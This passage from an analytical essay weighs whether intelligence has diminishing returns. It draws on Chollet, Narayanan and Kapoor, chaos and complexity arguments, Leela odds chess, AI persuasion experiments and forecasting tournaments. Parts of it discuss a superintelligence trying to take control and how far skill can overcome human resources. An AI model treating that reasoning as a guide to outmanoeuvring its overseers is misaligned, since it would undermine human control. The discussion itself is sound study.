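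Ignoring consent would not remove every delay. Suppose that two of the eight years of trials in the drug programme go on paperwork, approvals and finding volunteers. An instant thinker that ignored these steps would finish in six years instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.67 instead of 1.25. It would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. A trip to Mars would also involve delays, because the usual journey takes about seven months and the planets are in the right positions for it only about every 26 months.

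Slow experiments offer less protection in a contest, because they slow both sides and an attacker only has to be faster than the defenders. Computer attacks also give feedback within seconds, with no need for a five-year follow-up study. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about biology and still expect very high returns in computer security, finance or propaganda. The slow-experiment argument is strongest when a system needs new physical technology to win, such as the nanotechnology RobertM has in mind.

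### An imagined software boom

Software development involves few slow experiments, so it is a useful place to look for other bottlenecks. Suppose AI leads programmers across the industry to write three times as much code, but they release 30% more programs and total downloads stay the same.

Each release would then take more than twice as much code as before. A rise of 30% is also less than the 50% that the equal-weights model with an elasticity of 0.5 would predict. Besides writing a program's code, someone has to decide what the program should do, check that it works, and take responsibility for releasing it. If AI speeds up only the writing, work will pile up at the other steps.

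Other explanations would fit the same figures. Some of the extra code may be worth little, because people attempt minor improvements once they take less effort. Some of it may not have been released yet. Downloads are also limited by users' time and by how many apps of each kind they need. When one program gains users, another often loses them, so total downloads could stay flat even if every program improved.

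In this imagined case, doing much more cognitive work of the present kind increases finished products much less and doesn't increase use at all. Amodei's general point could therefore hold even in a field with no cells to grow or patients to follow, but only measurements of real programmers could show whether it does. A country of geniuses might do better than these programmers because it could also take over the deciding and checking.

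Even real figures of this kind would not show what smarter work could do. A much better programmer might write less code and release one program that millions of people want, or find a way to test software that removes the need for most human checking. Totals for code, releases and downloads cannot distinguish better thinking from more thinking. A more direct test would give a weaker model and a stronger one the same budget, number of attempts and human reviewers, and compare how many people used what each made.

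## Whether intelligence itself has a useful upper limit

If experiments were free and instant, and nobody needed permission for anything, most of the limits Amodei listed would disappear, but a better mind might still gain little. Some researchers suspect that able people in many important fields are like the child who never loses at noughts and crosses, because they already get nearly as much out of the available evidence as anyone could.

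AI Impacts, a research group, reasons that humans might not be at much of a disadvantage against a superintelligence that tried to take control if they are already close to the upper limit of performance in many skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI, but that the disadvantage would be serious if they are far below it in important skills.

### Chollet's conversion ratio

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring AI capabilities, argued that intelligence has a ceiling in a series of March 2026 posts, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet objects to treating intelligence as an unlimited quantity like height, which would allow a future AI to have an IQ of 10,000. He calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a perfect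 sphere, more polishing makes hardly any difference.

The ratio is between experience and skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had already argued that AI researchers need a definition of intelligence that allows comparisons between systems and with humans. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to the 2026 posts, describes Chollet's definition as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. If m is the smallest number of examples from which any learner could master a task, and n is the number that a particular learner needs, the learner's efficiency is

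e = m / n

which can't exceed 1. A person with an efficiency of 0.8 leaves room for improvement by a factor of only 1.25, but one with an efficiency of 0.01 leaves room for a factor of 100. Chollet writes that smart individuals "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet". That suggests something like the first figure, but it isn't a measurement.

Intelligence has an upper limit in theory. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI uses, considers every hypothesis a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. Genewein and colleagues explain that it makes the fewest mistakes of any method, on average over all computable environments. No computer can run it, and nobody knows how close an able person comes to it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems are counted.

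Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently, and cites their scores of about 85% on Chollet's ARC puzzles, which give only a few examples of each rule. His claim that AI systems score much lower is out of date. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version of the puzzles in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing power. The model had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its score doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a person.

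Even a learner at the bound might handle only a narrow range of problems. An engine that turns 45% of its fuel's energy into motion can become at most a third more efficient if the physical limit is 60%. But a lawnmower engine could be as efficient as a container ship's engine and still be unable to move the ship.

Towell's main argument is that people can think about only around seven things at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to relate them a few at a time, and may miss patterns that involve many of them together. Suppose someone sets each of 20 switches up or down at random, and a light comes on whenever an odd number are up. A person who sees only seven of the switches, or even 19, can't predict the light any better than by tossing a coin.

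Still, a person who suspects this kind of rule doesn't have to keep 20 switches in mind, because she can write down their positions and count. With some algebra and a record of slightly more than 500 trials, she could find the 20 switches that matter on a panel of 500. So tools help a lot once somebody has thought of the right kind of rule, as Chollet would expect, but they help much less with thinking of it.

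Towell's real-world example is AlphaFold, which did far better than decades of physical modelling at a problem that involves thousands of interactions at once. But AlphaFold is also a tool that people built, so whether it counts against Chollet's claim depends on which tools the humans in his comparison may use. Narayanan and Kapoor allow all of them, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. By that standard, no machine could be evidence that humans are below the ceiling, because people could always use it. Smith takes Chollet to mean groups of people with pre-AI computing tools. On that reading, the claim can be tested, and AlphaFold is evidence against it.

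Towell's argument from the No Free Lunch theorem is weaker. He cites the theorem, according to which no algorithm is best at every possible problem, to argue that human intelligence suits only the problems of our ancestors. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which contain no pattern to find, and it applies to machines too, so it doesn't show that a much better mind is possible for the world we live in.

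A larger working memory might even have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep models of the world because they take in and pass on information slowly. Machines that exchange data quickly may not need such models and so may never develop them. This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman ones in others. If so, we can infer little about an AI's other abilities from a ceiling on one.

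Chollet agrees that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he doesn't count these as intelligence and thinks people can mostly get them from tools. But RobertM defines returns by what a system can do, so someone who accepts Chollet's account of intelligence could still expect machines to be much more powerful than people.

Smith gives an example in which such advantages might matter more than cleverness. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because the method consists of many small tricks known to different employees. An AI that received recordings from all of them, and from sensors throughout the factory, might learn the method without being any cleverer than they are.

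### Errors that nobody can remove

Smith had raised a possibility similar to Chollet's a year earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about maths, but like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about where to have lunch. Smith thought AI would surpass Tao at maths but might never recommend lunch much better than a thoughtful friend could. How much someone enjoys a meal depends partly on the cook's mood and the noise from the next table, which no adviser can know in advance.

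Irreducible error is the part of a prediction error that no reasoner could remove, even with all the information it could obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this error is high in many important areas and that human performance is already close to the limit. They accept that machines play chess far better than people, but attribute this to speed, which they think makes no difference to most real tasks. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the overall system.

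They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that all obtainable information leaves an event with a 70% chance. A forecaster who gives it a probability of q can expect a squared error of

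0.7 · (1 − q)² + 0.3 · q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The best forecast is 70%, and it still has an expected error of 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.22, so a perfect reasoner would reduce the expected error by only 0.01.

That small improvement could be worth a lot in a competition. Suppose a bet that pays a dollar costs 60 cents, and one bettor knows that the true chance of winning is 70%. If she stakes a quarter of her money each time, the fraction that makes it grow fastest in the long run, a typical run of 100 such bets will multiply it almost ninefold. Other traders would presumably notice before then, but being slightly better can clearly bring large returns even when the average score is near perfect.

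The limit of 0.21 also depends on which information counts as obtainable. Suppose that half of the events that appear to have a 70% chance really have a 95% chance, and the other half a 45% chance, and that a good enough analyst could use public records to tell them apart. The lowest possible average error is then about 0.15. A record of human forecasts shows only how well people have done, so it can't show that nobody could do better. For example, people who watched only seven of the 20 switches would have an average error of 0.25, and might reasonably conclude that the light was random.

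Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need more precision. For example, they don't know how much to allow for forecasters who are habitually overconfident, or for persuaders who run out of patience. They also criticize tests of AI persuasion in which people give up nothing, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. People often donate to charity anyway, so these tests may not show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

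This is a fair criticism of the tests, but a system could gain a lot of influence without persuading anyone to act against their interests. It could persuade investors that a company will make them rich, or voters that a candidate will lower their taxes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be.

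### Chaos and control

More data doesn't always make prediction much easier. Smith quotes an argument by Clifford Sosin that a reasoner fills the gaps between known facts, which works almost magically in coding and maths but poorly in complex systems. Chaotic systems, which Amodei also listed among his limits, are the clearest example. If errors in measuring such a system double every two days, measuring k times as precisely extends a forecast by

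2 · log₂(k) days

Measuring 1,000 times as precisely adds about 20 days, and measuring a million times as precisely adds about 40.

Pinball becomes unpredictable much sooner. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. If it started at the size of an atom, it is now as large as a disk, and nobody can tell which way the ball will go next.

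Heninger concludes that chaos limits how skilled a player can become. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, concludes more generally that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems. It also notes that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion, and that a superintelligence might do this better. For example, an insurer can estimate how often London will flood, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a particular day ten years from now.

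A reply on LessWrong, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, objects that this kind of argument would also have ruled out humans becoming more capable than other apes, which happened in an equally chaotic world. This shows that ceilings on some skills don't imply a ceiling on power over the world, although it doesn't refute the ceiling in pinball.

Steering also requires less prediction than it might seem to. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another, responding to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argued that control usually means avoiding situations that only a genius could handle. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and let it come to rest before aiming, so they don't need to predict 12 bounces.

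Frequent small corrections work too. Suppose that a broom balanced on someone's hand leans twice as far from upright each second. Left alone, a lean of 1 millimetre would exceed a metre after ten seconds. Now suppose that the person measures the lean every second, with an error of up to 1 millimetre, and moves to cancel what she measured. If x is the lean and x̂ is her measurement of it, the lean one second later is

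2 · (x − x̂)

which is never more than 2 millimetres. She can keep the broom upright indefinitely without knowing where her hand will be in a minute.

Sensitivity to small changes can even reduce the force needed to steer a system. If effects double every two days, a push 20 days in advance can be about a thousand times weaker than one at the last moment. In the 1980s NASA used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it had not been built to visit. But aiming such a push requires knowing where it will lead, and measurement errors grow as fast as the push's effects. NASA could aim its burns because it could track a spacecraft in nearly empty space very precisely. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would one day control unstable processes in general, including the weather, but nobody can yet steer a hurricane.

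### The limits in DeepMind's table

Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits that would apply to any superintelligence, several of them from physics. The physical limits include the two that Amodei mentioned, the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit, as well as limits on how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

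The human brain is a long way from these limits. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second, and light is 2.5 million times as fast. The brain uses about 20 watts, which by Landauer's principle is enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A high estimate of the signals passing between its neurons is 10¹⁵ per second. Even if imitating each signal meant erasing a thousand bits, the same power could in principle support about 7,000 times as many signals. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but physics doesn't require intelligence to stop near the human level.

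Other limits concern acting on the world and knowing about it. Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough have to run in real time. Some logically possible arrangements of matter would take more space or energy than anyone has, and the feasible ones still take time to build. Measurements have finite precision, which limits how precisely anyone can know or control the world.

Logic and mathematics also set limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel had proved a few years earlier that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions about numbers unanswered. Both results would apply to a superintelligence, but it could still work out whether a great many particular programs stop.

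Genewein and colleagues conclude that such limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate whole human brains or restore the pre-industrial climate. A limit rules out only the feats that would break it. As far as anyone knows, curing ageing doesn't require sending messages faster than light or solving the halting problem, so those limits don't rule it out. The details of human biology might still make a cure impossible.

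### The argument from computational complexity

One item on the list, computational complexity, has itself become an argument against superintelligence. Complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. To find the shortest route through 20 cities by checking every route, a computer would have to check about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 24 cities in the same time.

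The science-fiction author Ramez Naam and the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold have used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI's powers will be limited. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026) makes the related argument that fears about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, and that complexity theory's precise idea of hardness is a better guide to what AI can do.

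The essayist Gwern replied to Naam and Myhrvold in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. As he restated it, they argue that most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It would therefore get only slightly larger rewards, which would have only small effects in the long run. Gwern thinks each step of this argument is doubtful or false.

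The usual hardness results concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot can follow barcodes on the floor if it can't find its way as well as a person.

Encryption shows that intelligence has real limits, but that they may matter little. A good cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. More intelligence doesn't help with guessing. But breaking the cipher is only one way to read a message. Gwern points out that America's National Security Agency has got around encryption by tapping cables, stealing keys and putting hardware into computers while they were in the post.

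Small advantages can also bring large rewards. Gwern describes a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency from its routes. If its costs were 97% of its revenue, cutting them by 1.5% would increase its profits by almost half. He also notes that humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans now control much of the planet. The comparison is rough, because brains differ in more than their number of neurons and culture explains much of what humans have achieved, but it illustrates how diminishing marginal returns can add up to a large total.

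Complexity still matters after Gwern's reply, although another LessWrong post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI* defended complexity theory as a decent rule of thumb, especially for approximate answers to typical cases. For example, sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. To show that a particular feat is out of reach, a sceptic would have to show that it depends on solving a hard problem, and that an AI couldn't get around the problem with an approximation, an easier special case or a different plan. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AI systems are omnipotent, and that any stronger claim requires a detailed analysis of particular tasks and resources.

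### Regularities too diffuse for people

Smith has also suggested how machines could exceed the apparent ceiling without being much better than people at human kinds of reasoning. For decades, researchers looked for simple laws to explain how people communicate in words and made little progress. Large language models then learned to write fluently, though nobody fully understands how. Smith calls the regularities they use "cloud laws", which are patterns that technology can exploit but that are too complex and diffuse for any individual to grasp or explain.

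He wonders whether economies, societies, plasmas and turbulent air also follow cloud laws. If many such things do, he writes, then Chollet is wrong. A large group of scientists can't just combine their memories, because each has to notice part of the pattern and put it into words for the rest. A machine could use the whole pattern at once. Some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irreducible would then be irreducible only for people.

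Smith presents this as speculation, and language may be an unusually favourable case. People have written trillions of words, and every sentence is another example of the patterns a model has to learn. An economist trying to predict recessions has far fewer examples, because the United States has had only about a dozen since the Second World War. Many complicated patterns would fit all of them, and a larger memory would not help the economist tell which patterns will hold next time.

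## Evidence from differences among people and from machines that exceed them

Nobody has observed a mind far above the human level, but people can observe smaller differences in intelligence and their effects. Humans are cleverer than other apes, some humans are cleverer than others, and machines now outperform the best people at chess and a few other activities. These cases are some evidence about the returns claim, though none involves the kind of gap that RobertM has in mind.

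### From apes to humans

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's. There are eight billion humans and perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, which survive largely where people have chosen to preserve some forest. The argument is that if tripling the number of neurons gave humans that much more power, another increase of similar size might have a similar effect.

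Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate intelligence because they compare professors with politicians when they should compare humans with mice. He says the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that starts with simpler animals. He answers the common objection that cleverness is no match for a gun or a large bank account by noting that humans invented both guns and money.

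A better objection is that culture and numbers explain most of the gap. At least 200,000 years ago, people with brains about as large as ours lived in small bands and used stone tools. Brains have stayed much the same size since then, and nearly all the growth in human power has come as people accumulated knowledge and had more children. A modern adult left alone in a rainforest, with no inherited knowledge of what to eat, might well do worse than a chimpanzee. A commenter on Smith's essay at Noahpinion made the same point about institutions, writing that humans won by building structures that let them cooperate on a large scale.

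In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but about twice as good at social tasks such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger. This suggests that young children differ from other apes largely in their ability to learn from each other.

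But chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build a culture, and theirs amounts to a few techniques such as cracking nuts with stones. Culture explains the gap only because humans have the kind of intelligence that can sustain it. In terms of S = F(I, X), a rise in I allowed X, which includes accumulated knowledge, to grow for thousands of generations. The total return was enormous, but most of it came extremely slowly.

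It is much less clear whether anything similar could happen again. Humans already have a culture that accumulates, so a better mind can't gain one for the first time, though it could add to the existing one faster and would begin with everything people have written down. Past increases in neuron count have also had very unequal effects. A rhesus macaque has about 6 billion neurons and a chimpanzee about 28 billion, a larger proportional increase than the one from chimpanzee to human, yet chimpanzees gained nothing like our control over the planet. The ape comparison is good evidence that more intelligence can transform what a species is able to do, but weak evidence that the next increase will.

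### High ability among people

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to find children with exceptional ability and follow them through life. They took the SAT, an American university entrance test, by about the age of 13. In one group of 1,975, all roughly in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, about a quarter went on to earn doctorates, compared with 1% or 2% of Americans in general. In another group of 320, who were in the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% had doctorates by the age of 38. In odds, that is

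(0.44 / 0.56) / (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 2.4

so the odds of a doctorate were more than twice as high in the rarer group. Doctorates are a poor measure of achievement, but the researchers also looked at patents and scientific publications among 1,586 participants in the top 1%. Even among people with the same highest degree, those who had scored higher in mathematics as children were more likely to have produced at least one.

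Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) looked in the wider population for a level of ability above which a higher score stopped helping, and found none. Their paper *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* combined four studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Ability in youth explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation in later outcomes, depending on the outcome, such as education or health. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more.

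A Swedish study appears to contradict this. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on the test for military service. Average ability rose steeply with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

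The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Suppose that a country has 1,000 brilliant people, of whom 10% become very rich, and 100,000 fairly able people, of whom 1% do. A brilliant person is ten times as likely to get very rich, yet 1,000 of the 1,100 very rich people are only fairly able. So ability may still improve people's chances of getting very rich despite the Swedish plateau, but the plateau does show that family background, luck or other qualities matter a great deal at the top. This counts against expecting the cleverest agent always to end up in charge.

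Neither study covers ability far beyond the ordinary. In a random sample of 48,558 people, we would expect only one or two to have an IQ of 160 or more. Income is also partly competitive, so if an able person gets a job that someone else would have got, she gains more than society does.

Studies of humans can lead us to underestimate or overestimate a system far outside the human range. All humans think at about the same speed with brains built on the same plan, and none can run a million copies of themselves. Somebody who had studied only human messengers would have learned that faster runners deliver letters a little sooner, but not what a telegraph would do. Conversely, a trend that is linear between IQs of 80 and 140 may not stay linear over a range ten times as wide. Machines that already outperform the best people provide a more direct test.

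### What skill is worth in chess pieces

In an odds game, the stronger chess player begins with some pieces missing. This makes chess one of the few activities in which people can measure how far intelligence can make up for a lack of material resources.

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. On 29 November 2025, 17 people in Jerusalem played 31 games against a version of it that started without a rook. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the program moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. The humans' average rating was 2166, which is very strong for a club player, so by the Elo formula the program performed at about 2321 without the rook. In each of the five games the program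 lost, the human played with at least 97% accuracy, as judged by another program.

The program's advantage is much greater in faster games. In games of three minutes each plus two seconds a move, the rook-odds program scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Its performance rating was 2909, about 600 points higher than in the slow games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a rook-odds match in the same format by 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman estimates that rook odds make a slow game fair for a player rated about 2400, and knight odds for one rated about 2600.

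Strong players sometimes lose to the program in blitz even when it gives them odds of a queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered to the first strong titled player to finish ahead in 30 consecutive blitz games at those odds. At three minutes a game, the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added one second per move, and after several more days the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. Kaufman is sure that every extra minute would weaken the program's results.

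Results in slow games support this. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former American champion, beat the program 4.5 to 3.5 in January 2025, when it played without a knight and he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. He won the first two games by locking the pawns to keep the position closed, a type of position that has long been difficult for computers.

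Adaptation to odds play, rather than general chess strength, made the difference at odds. In March 2024 the ordinary program lost to David Navara by 7 to 3 at knight odds, but an adapted version later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, by 9.5 to 4.5. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess programs, explains that finding the best moves matters much less at odds than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving up more pawns. A player who starts a rook down should lose to a perfect opponent, so the program wins by giving a fallible one many chances to go wrong.

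In steering, then, a large advantage in skill can make up for a large disadvantage in resources. How large a disadvantage it can make up for depends heavily on how much time the less skilled side has to think. People facing a cleverer adversary would therefore benefit from slowing the contest down, and would benefit even more from having a program of their own. Someone with an extra rook and a modern engine to consult would beat Leela almost every time. Most games between engines end in draws when they start level, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, so skill that is overwhelming against people gives very little advantage against an equal.

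The analogy is limited because chess is simpler than the world. Leela can't acquire extra pieces, threaten its opponent or invent a new kind of piece, and a human opponent can't call the police or unplug the computer. Chess shows that skill can make up for having less material, but we can't infer from it how large a disadvantage skill could overcome elsewhere.

### Persuasion against champions and canvassers

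Kobi Hackenburg works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

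The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI systems also outperformed the ordinary people who had done best in a tournament of 1,154 entrants by 5.6 points, and ordinary people chosen at random by 8.2 points.

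Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, and see which of their own conversations had worked and what the system would have written at any point. The debaters ended up only about one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans was higher than the average for the AI systems.

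When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims the AI system made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%, and people were mostly unable to tell true claims from false ones.

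The advantage extended to raising money. Eighteen canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the average donation was 6.6 pence higher with the canvassers and 21.3 pence higher with the model.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, five to ten months after their conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, the latter indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

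This is strong evidence against the general idea that skilled humans are already near the limit of persuasion by text. It has little bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. The fundraising experiment involved a bonus of only £1, so it is open to the objection they had already made to such tests.

The result also fits their view that machines win mainly through speed. Per message, the AI system was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, and it may have been slightly less so, since it averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation and only tied with debaters who averaged 4.7. In Bostrom's terms, the experiments found speed superintelligence in persuasion and no sign of quality superintelligence. This doesn't protect the people being persuaded, because nobody will make a real system type slowly, and one model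 can hold millions of conversations at once. But it supports Amodei's expectation that many fast minds could achieve a great deal more than it supports the idea that a mind could talk anyone into anything.

Getting people to listen may be harder than convincing them. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people would choose to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. A persuader who wants lasting influence would also have to keep talking to people, and opponents could use chatbots too.

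### Forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that machines would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting. People already differ widely in this skill. In a 2015 study described by Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that "superforecasters", the most accurate people in earlier tournaments, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most people evidently forecast far less accurately than is possible.

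AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a website where people compete to predict events, reported that humans were still ahead and projected that AI systems might overtake its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. The professionals beat the programs again in a Metaculus tournament that ran from January to April, with 173 programs and 297 scored questions. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* found that professional teams had won every such comparison up to then.

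In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own set of forecasting questions. On 5 September an AI system won the summer Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing companies, explains the improvement. He thinks the machines' judgement is still generally worse than a good human's, but he also thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on it because they lack the time for a proper analysis. A machine can do a week's research in half an hour, and Preseen's machine read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He also warns that the cups are closer to exhibitions than to strict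 tests.

Neither parity nor one tournament win amounts to meaningfully outperforming trained teams, so the prediction still holds, though only narrowly. We would see parity if humans were at the limit and machines had just reached it, but also if machines were passing the human level on their way up. It will become clear in the next few years which is happening. If forecasting scores level off while the same models keep getting better at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a much stronger case.

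Some people already claim profits that would be hard to explain if nobody could beat the crowd. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. Luck is a possible explanation. At fair odds, no betting strategy gives a chance of more than

35 / 1,940,000 ≈ 1 in 55,000

of doing this. That sounds decisive until one remembers how many people bet. If a million customers all gambled as boldly as they could, about 18 would manage it by luck, and nobody writes articles about the rest. FutureSearch, another of the companies, reported a more ordinary gain of 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also passes on a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, and its writer believes it, but a founder's account of his own returns needs an audit.

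An agent that forecasts events very well can still steer them badly if it doesn't know what its own actions would change. Someone who wants to prevent a recession, for example, needs to know how its probability would change if the central bank cut interest rates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this kind about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasting questions. Experts there thought the systems had improved since but remained below the top human forecasters.

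### Mathematics and who checked it

Superhuman thinking, if it exists, should appear first in mathematics, because mathematics doesn't require a laboratory, patients or permission. Smith wrote in Noahpinion that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Around the same time, AI also settled an important open question in quantum cryptography.

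The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example,

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For this rule it equals 1 everywhere, and there is a rule of the same type that undoes it, namely (x − y², y). The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether this always works. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, must there be an inverse rule made only of addition and multiplication?

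A disproof of a statement like this is usually a counterexample, which is much easier to check than to find. One computes the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and then looks for two different inputs that give the same output, because then no rule could recover the input from the output. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic with software, so nobody has to trust the company that built the model.

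Company announcements have been less reliable where checking takes more work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that the model had found existing papers by other people. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself. Smith writes in passing that solving Erdős problems has since become almost child's play for the best models, but that claim would need checking problem by problem.

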